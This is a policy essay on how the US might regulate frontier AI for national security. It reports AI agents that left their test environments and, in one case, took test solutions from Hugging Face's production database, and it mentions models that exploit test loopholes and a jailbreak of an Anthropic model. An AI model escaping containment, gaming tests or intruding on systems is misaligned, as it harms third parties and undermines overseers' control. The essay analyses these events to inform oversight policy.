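# Targeted, sectoral and comprehensive regulation of frontier AI for national security

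## Frontier AI, three models of regulation, and US law so far

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, calls AI "general-purpose" if it can perform a wide variety of tasks in different settings. The same model may draft contracts and debug web servers. Governments take an interest because some of the tasks these models can perform are dangerous. A model that repairs software can also help someone break into it, and a model that tutors biology students may also give useful information to someone who wants to make a weapon. The United States has argued for three years over how to govern that risk, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no statute on it.

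### What developers know about their own models

Developers train a frontier model rather than programming its skills one by one. They set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called model weights, and a training process tunes them on huge quantities of text and other data until the model predicts the data well. Later rounds of training make the model more useful and teach it to refuse certain requests. Developers then test the model to find out what it can do, and the results sometimes surprise them.

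Hacking ability can rise sharply from one AI model to another. In April 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports what the company's staff found in a month of testing. One experiment used flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had discovered. Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. A month before, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the new model to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute the jump to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the gains that help a model patch a flaw also help it exploit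 one.

Testing before release reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, they say that how models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Developers also cannot test for uses that nobody has thought of, and customers connect models to their own tools and data. If a developer publishes a model's weights, making it "open-weight", anyone can download the model and train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

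Few firms develop frontier AI. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the leading companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought that governments could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies in the world, because hardly anyone else can pay for the chips, data centres and electricity that a frontier training run needs. His argument explicitly assumes that more computing power in training will continue to produce more capable models. If cheaper methods caught up, more firms could develop frontier models, and regulators would find them harder to identify. There is some sign of movement in that direction. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although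 bigger training runs still help.

### Three models of regulation

Proposals to govern AI differ first in how much they cover.

| | Which developers | Which uses | Which harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | The few whose models could cause a catastrophe | Any use, since the duties attach to the model | Catastrophic risk only: mass death, serious injury or very large damage, with figures that each law sets |
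| **Sectoral** | Whoever supplies or runs AI in the field | Those inside one field, such as health, energy or finance | The harms that the field's regulator already polices |
| **Comprehensive** | Many or most, large and small | Many, across the economy | Many, from discrimination to catastrophe |

A targeted rule applies to the model itself and places duties on its developer, often before release, regardless of how customers later use the product. Lawmakers therefore need a way to identify dangerous models in advance. Belfield concedes that a model's capabilities would be a more direct test, but developers often learn them only after training. Governments have used a compute threshold as a proxy, applying the rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. US bills usually set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, is a targeted proposal.

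Sectoral regulation governs AI according to the field in which it is used. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, has created pathways for AI in medical imaging, but a firm that trained an underlying model doesn't have to deal with the agency unless it enters that market. Comprehensive regulation covers many kinds of AI and many kinds of harm under one law.

If a model can find flaws in the control software of a power station, a targeted law would require its developer to assess that ability and guard against its misuse. A sectoral regime would have the energy regulator tell power companies how to protect their systems and how they may use AI on them, but would not regulate the developer. A comprehensive law could do both, and might also govern the software a bank uses to judge loan applicants.

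The three labels fit single provisions better than whole laws, because real documents mix the models. The main American example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It took a targeted approach in one section, which required reports from developers of the largest models. The next section was sectoral and told the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to assess AI risks in their own fields. The order also had a comprehensive element, since before both sections it set out eight principles for the whole government, which covered workers, consumers, civil rights and privacy.

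### Breadth and strictness

Whether a rule is targeted, sectoral or comprehensive does not determine how strict it is. Any of the three can invite cooperation, compel disclosure, require tests, or forbid release without a licence.

The breadth of regulation is separate from its strictness, though the two are easily confused in argument. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that comprehensive regulation may be years away and recommends targeted steps in the meantime, which it describes as relatively light-touch. The government would share intelligence with companies, obtain more information from them and help develop best practices. Narrow regulation can also be strict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that the government should have the power to block a frontier model if outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable. This would affect only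 a few firms, but it is among the strictest forms of regulation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes the proposal, along with Amodei's demand for protection against political favouritism.

All four combinations exist in practice. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 was narrow because it applied to only a handful of firms, and mild because it did not stop firms that had reported from releasing their models.

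On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it gave access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Rozenshtein explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everybody. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both models, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The rule bound only one company but cut off every customer of the two models, including Americans, which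 shows that the number of firms a rule covers is a poor guide to how many people it affects.

Colorado's AI law is mild but applies across industries. In 2024 the state enacted a stricter law, which would have required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI to assess risks and take other precautions against discrimination. Colorado repealed that law in May 2026, before those duties took effect, and replaced it with one that requires companies to tell people when they use AI to make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The European Union's AI Act is both broad and strict. It bans some uses of AI and puts binding duties on many others. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the British think tank BISI, gives August 2, 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers.

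Fear of licensing is not by itself a reason to reject targeted rules, since a targeted rule may require only a report. Making a targeted rule stricter would not satisfy a critic who thinks it covers too little.

### Federal policy from 2023 to 2026

The US government began with voluntary commitments, which the Biden administration obtained in July 2023 from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies agreed to run internal and external security tests before releasing a product.

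Executive Order 14110 followed on October 30 and made part of this mandatory. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

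That definition depends on abilities that a company may discover late, and the order also set a threshold for training compute. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The general threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that threshold.

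Companies above the threshold had to describe their training plans and the security around them. They also had to disclose who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

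A president needs legal authority to impose duties on private companies, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes the act as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. Such a law is a much better basis for a duty about weapons and cyberattack than for the order's wider aims, such as preventing discrimination. Most of the order did not bind companies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying primarily to the government.

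The same entry now lists the order as defunct. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The rescission also ended the policy behind the reporting duty. A later president can withdraw any duty that rests on an executive order, which is one reason why people who disagree on most other issues in this debate look to Congress.

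For the next year and a half the federal government relied mostly on cooperation. In June 2025 the Commerce Department established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Congress legislated that year on intimate deepfakes rather than frontier AI. California and New York enacted frontier AI laws, while Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

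Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability caused alarm in Washington, NPR reported. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before wider release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that the order authorizes no mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as a shift from AI safety, meaning building human values into AI, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. Ten days after the signing, the administration sent the letter to Anthropic, exercising a licensing power in one case even though it had disclaimed a general one. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will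 have to supply the standards and the procedure.

In mid-September, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. None had become a federal statute on frontier AI by early December, although Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the November midterm elections could bring a federal standard.

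Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Supporters of targeted rules think they can resolve this dilemma by regulating only the handful of firms whose models could do catastrophic harm. Can rules confined to national security risk reduce that risk and still leave room for innovation?

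## The national security risks that motivate oversight

Advocates of federal oversight usually point to five dangers: cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, models that act outside their developer's control, theft of model weights by a foreign state, and AI that speeds up AI research. The best form of regulation depends first on how each danger turns into harm, because a rule can interrupt only some of the steps. A law for developers could do a good deal about who gets to use a dangerous model, but nothing about a hospital that leaves old software running or a laboratory supplier that doesn't check its customers. By late 2026, the evidence was strong for cyberattack, mixed for biology and thin for stolen weights.

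### Cyberattack

To do damage with an AI model, an attacker needs access to a model that can find flaws in software, a target with such a flaw, and a working way to exploit it before the target's owner installs a fix. Developers control access to the model. They can test it before release, offer it only to vetted customers, watch for suspicious use and train it to refuse harmful requests. Refusals are the weakest of these measures because a user may get round them with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Fixing the flaw is up to whoever makes and runs the software, so a rule for AI developers doesn't cover it.

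When Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from the public in April 2026, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in a month. Anthropic does not say how many were critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

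Anthropic sells access to its models, so outside checks on these numbers matter. The best check comes from a separate project in which Anthropic ran Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source programs. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical, so the model had overrated nearly a third of the real flaws. Anthropic gives no comparable review of the partners' 10,000 findings.

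An attacker who finds a software flaw must still exploit it to break into a system. The working attacks on Firefox that Carlini and colleagues reported are evidence that Mythos Preview could do this. More evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an attack takes many stages. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges from start to finish.

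Other developers were close behind. OpenAI (2026) cites an AISI evaluation in which models such as its own GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain complex attacks over long periods. The US government was worried enough about the GPT-5.6 series to ask for a delay. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the models to government-approved partners for about two weeks while CAISI ran more safety tests. Anthropic had warned in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of them. If Anthropic is right, a rule that holds back one dangerous model gives defenders some months to prepare, and possibly less time if it binds only one developer.

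### Chemical and biological weapons

Somebody who wants to cause mass death with a pathogen has to choose one, learn how to produce it, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and spread the pathogen. Models can help most with the learning. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, filtering certain answers, and testing before release how much help a model gives. Controls on laboratories and their suppliers address the later steps and don't require an AI law.

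Two studies from February 2026 measured how much models help novices, with very different results. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had results from experts who used only the internet, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with them, which suggests that the novices weren't using the models as effectively as they could have.

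*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how LLM assistance affects novices' work in a real laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, each person worked alone on tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers taught participants safety and how to use the models, but no biology, and did not tell them which materials they needed.

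Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The models seemed to help somewhat with individual steps. In growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without them, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

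This is the strongest available evidence for the sceptics' view that materials and skills remain the obstacle. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that people learn by doing and that written instructions leave out. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any model. The models ran without their developers' safety filters, so the filters can't explain the weak result.

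But nine completions are very few. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with models more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it by three quarters. The models' mistakes also held people back, in addition to their own lack of manual skill. The chat logs show that in one task, molecular cloning, the models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Newer models may well make fewer of these errors of knowledge. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and repeating it with current ones would be very useful. Hong and colleagues also studied people who began with almost no skill, so the trial does not show how much a trained microbiologist or a state weapons programme would gain.

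Neither study tested chemical weapons. The steps are similar to those for biological weapons, but the materials and laboratory skills differ, so one can't assume the biology results apply to chemical weapons, whether or not they indicate a risk.

### Models acting outside their developer's control

Unlike the risks described so far, this one can arise without anyone meaning harm. A developer's own staff could give a task to an agent, a model that operates tools and computers by itself over many steps. The agent could pursue the task in a way nobody intended and, if its isolation fails, act on other people's systems before anyone stops it. A rule could require secure test environments, live monitoring, a working way to shut an agent down, and prompt incident reports.

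In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got out of its test environment, searched for the solutions to the test, and took them from the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had turned off the safeguards it applies to its public products. The agent ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release.

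Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials for the company's services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. Most of the dates in the table below come from the security firm Rescana, and the last date comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

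| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The agent tries to leave OpenAI's test environment |
| 11 | The intrusion into Hugging Face begins |
| 13 | Hugging Face contains it |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agent it was |
| 18–19 | OpenAI finds supporting evidence internally |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts, and reported it to the police. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity internally. Sources told Reuters that the company did not notice for a week, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*. These accounts can both be true, and Rescana's dates are consistent with OpenAI discovering the activity about a week late. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before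 its agents broke out* that, weeks earlier, OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident two or three days after it found the evidence, so a deadline for reporting known incidents would have changed little, and better monitoring would have made much more difference. A duty that starts only when a developer releases a model would not have covered the prototype.

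Anthropic then disclosed on July 30 that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to Lau and colleagues, the company blamed a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. A few days later, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described further unauthorised actions by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was one of two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department had briefly put under export controls in June. Anthropic then found a fourth case of its own, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

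Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The cases may not be independent. According to Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, the three companies' incidents reportedly involved one contractor, so a single firm's poor practice could account for several of them. That would be a reason to set standards for testers as well as developers. The shared contractor would not account for all the evidence, however, because Cross also reports an AISI study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%).

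Nobody outside the companies knows how common smaller lapses are. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A number that large probably includes many trivial events, and without a common definition of an incident the public can't tell which were serious.

### Theft of model weights by a foreign state

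Whoever holds a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, monitoring or list of approved customers. To use stolen weights, a state would have to break into the developer's network, gain access to the weights, copy them out and run the model on its own chips. Regulation could require stronger security at the first three steps, limit how many employees can access the weights, and require developers to report a theft immediately. Prevention matters more here than for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch that model off but can't take back a stolen copy.

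The public evidence is more about AI companies' general security than the security of model weights. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes AI agents that reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than half a day. Business systems are a different target from the machines that store weights, which a developer has strong reason to guard more closely. The July incident may be more informative because OpenAI's agent moved through part of the company's own research environment on its way out. If staff missed that, they might also miss a skilled human intruder. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

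If other companies soon match the best model, as Anthropic expects, stealing its weights would save a rival state the cost of training and perhaps some months of work. Those months could matter if the model can find flaws that defenders have not yet fixed. Theft would also bypass any decision to delay or limit the model's release. But a rival can get some of the same benefit without stealing the weights. It can learn a developer's methods, which security around the weights does not protect, or train its own model on the stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation that US agencies accuse Chinese firms of using.

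### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If each generation speeds up work on the next, models may gain dangerous abilities before anyone has the tests, safeguards or patched software to cope with them. Dario Amodei wrote in September that this process "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". This risk can arise without an attacker or an accident, and it makes the other four risks arrive sooner. A rule could require developers to report how much their research is accelerating or to let outside evaluators check, or it could impose further duties once the pace passes a set level.

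The fullest outside measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from mid-August, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

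That figure rests mainly on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

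METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but calls that a guess. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is much surer that growth in computing power is not the explanation. They also report METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might. METR found no shortage of data or computing power that would obviously slow progress. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite its limits.

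A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through the arithmetic. Cotra is on METR's staff but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training and on methods that get more out of the same computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to make up the whole difference. If methods normally supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they normally supply two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.

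Better methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, and assumes that the two matter equally. Output then grows with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold. Cotra's estimate rests on a long chain of assumptions, which magnifies any error in the starting figure. With METR's lower starting figure of 1.4, the same formula gives only about three times the labour before the adjustment for harder ideas.

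Outsiders can't easily decide between these figures, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a fair concern and also a security argument. But METR was there by invitation, and Anthropic controlled what the public could read. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's policy also has a later threshold, for a doubling of progress due to AI, and Cotra judged that the company had passed it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects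 rather than those it has observed.

### How large are the risks?

The two sides mostly agree that the models have these abilities but disagree about how much damage those abilities will do outside tests. The biology trial gives sceptics good reason to doubt that high scores on computer-based tests mean a novice would be dangerous in a laboratory. They extend the point to other fields, noting that simulated networks lack the security staff on duty at a real company and that benchmark problems are clearer than those in real work. METR warns that the acceleration it measured may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade.

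In the intrusion into Hugging Face, an AI agent attacked a real company, found new ways into its systems without seeing their source code, and got what it was looking for. But the conditions were generous, because OpenAI had removed the safeguards, told the models to hack and let them use a large amount of computing power. A criminal with an ordinary subscription would have none of these advantages without a comparable open-weight model or a reliable jailbreak. Hugging Face also stopped the intruder in about two days, though it lost some datasets and credentials. None of the incidents of 2026 caused anything close to mass death or very large damage, so predictions of catastrophe are extrapolations from smaller events and rising capabilities.

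Some sceptics read the incidents as accidents. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Gridinsoft argues that the useful question is whether containment and monitoring were strong enough, whatever one thinks about the agent's awareness. This seems right, and it is a good objection to stories about a machine rebellion. But the risk is not much lower if the incidents were accidents, because a careless test can damage a third party's systems as badly as a deliberate attack.

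Some argue that defenders gain too. Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July to promote open security tools, and Nvidia cited the Hugging Face case in support. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the requests contained real attack code. They turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. But the case does show that requiring stricter refusals for everybody would hurt some of the people the rule was meant to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic now run programmes that give verified security staff fuller access.

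Anthropic has done as much as anyone to publicise the danger, but it agrees with the sceptics that software will eventually be much safer. Until then, software is at risk because finding flaws has become quick and fixing them has not. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and they had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought that it had missed some of the patches. Still, a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and several maintainers asked the company to slow down because they had too few people to keep up. In June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws. Whether defenders gain an advantage depends on how quickly they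 can fix flaws before attackers get equally good models.

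## The case for voluntary review backed by existing federal powers

The Trump administration holds that the government can manage these risks under existing law. Developers voluntarily show their most capable models to federal agencies, the agencies use the advance notice to prepare defences, and officials can use their existing powers if needed. Events tested that position several times between June and December 2026, most severely in a dispute with Anthropic that reached a crisis ten days after the president signed the policy.

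### Why the White House prefers cooperation

One argument for voluntary review is speed. Congress usually needs months or years to pass a bill, while an agency can rewrite a test in weeks. Legislators also have to guess which AI abilities will matter once the law takes effect. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by late June a second company's models had raised the same concern in government. CSET argues that many useful measures need no new authority or resources, and that working out best practices with companies teaches the government what it could sensibly require later. A fixed standard for resisting jailbreaks, for example, might turn out to be infeasible, a problem the administration ran into in June.

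Supporters also expect voluntary cooperation to give the government earlier access to models. Companies control their unreleased models, but they need the government's classified knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. A company that volunteers may show officials an unfinished model and discuss its weaknesses frankly, while a company under a legal duty has reason to do only what its lawyers say is required. This is plausible, but it is a weak argument against a statute, which could require early access and still leave room for informal help. CSET itself thinks legislation may be necessary if companies do not volunteer important information.

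The White House cares most about the effect of mandates on American firms. Newsday reported that Trump said of an early draft of the order that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. David Sacks, his former AI czar, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

According to NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access*, officials spent weeks weighing the agencies' need to get ahead of new models against the wish to regulate lightly. The draft that Trump was due to sign on May 21 would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, and on June 2 he privately signed a version allowing 30 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice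 President Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, thought the two texts were practically the same and said the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

### Executive Order 14409

The review procedure is in section 3 of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set the procedure up, and it works as follows:

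1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how good models are at cyber operations, and they set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model, including one still under development, meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
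4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to partners, not its public release. If partners then had the model for a month before the public did, officials could see it two months before public release. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offers two days or none breaks no rule. The order also doesn't specify what officials should do if a test goes badly.

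Unlike Biden's order, this one sets no compute threshold, so the NSA can cover a cheaply trained model that is very good at hacking. It can also change the benchmark when models learn to beat it. Keeping the benchmark secret prevents attackers from learning which abilities the government fears most, but it also means that developers can't work out from public documents whether a model is covered, and nobody outside the government can check whether the NSA treats two similar models alike. The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so it wouldn't cover a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking.

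Under section 3(c), section 3 cannot be read as authority for any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That restriction applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Trump therefore declined to create a general licensing system but did not rule out an agency requiring a licence under another law.

Most of the order's binding provisions apply to the government. The order required CISA to issue directives to civilian agencies, and by the end of June CISA had given them 72 hours to patch the most dangerous flaws. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), this deadline applies only if a flaw is reachable from the internet, attackers are already exploiting it, they can automate the attack, and success would give them control of the system. The order also led to the Gold Eagle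 clearinghouse and told prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted hacking. These measures are the best evidence for the White House's view that existing powers can achieve a lot, since the government sped up patching in federal agencies without a new statute.

The review procedure took longer. Lau and colleagues report that the White House had shared draft standards with the leading developers by July 27 but had published none by the end of July. On August 3 and 4, it went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Goryachev's (2026) blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. This was roughly on schedule, but by then the government had already intervened against two companies without the framework.

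### The export controls on Anthropic

In June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. Bessent had led the administration's response to Mythos. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily, but Dario Amodei refused. He argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak", which was not a universal way around the model's safeguards, did not justify withdrawing the models from everyone.

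The two sides disagreed about a matter of degree. A universal jailbreak unlocks most of what a model's safeguards block, while a narrow one works only for certain requests. A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous if those requests concern, say, attacks on a power grid. There was no public standard for how severe a jailbreak had to be before a company should withdraw a model.

On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed the controls, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide.

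The usual basis for such controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations allow the Commerce Department to inform a single company by letter that a particular item needs a licence. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so the controls can apply to a company's own staff. The argument is weaker for ordinary customers, because someone abroad who sends questions to a model on an American server never receives the weights, and it is debatable whether the answers amount to an export of the model. Four House members from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to demand the legal basis for the controls and a timeline for restoring access.

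Export law was also poorly suited to the problem because it distinguishes people by nationality, and a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users, it could have complied with the letter and still left the flawed model open to everyone in the United States.

Legion LegalTech, a firm with developers in Canada, sued the federal government, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. The firm had no part in the dispute between Anthropic and the government. Its suit could have tested whether the controls were lawful, but the department soon lifted them, so a court may have little reason to decide the question.

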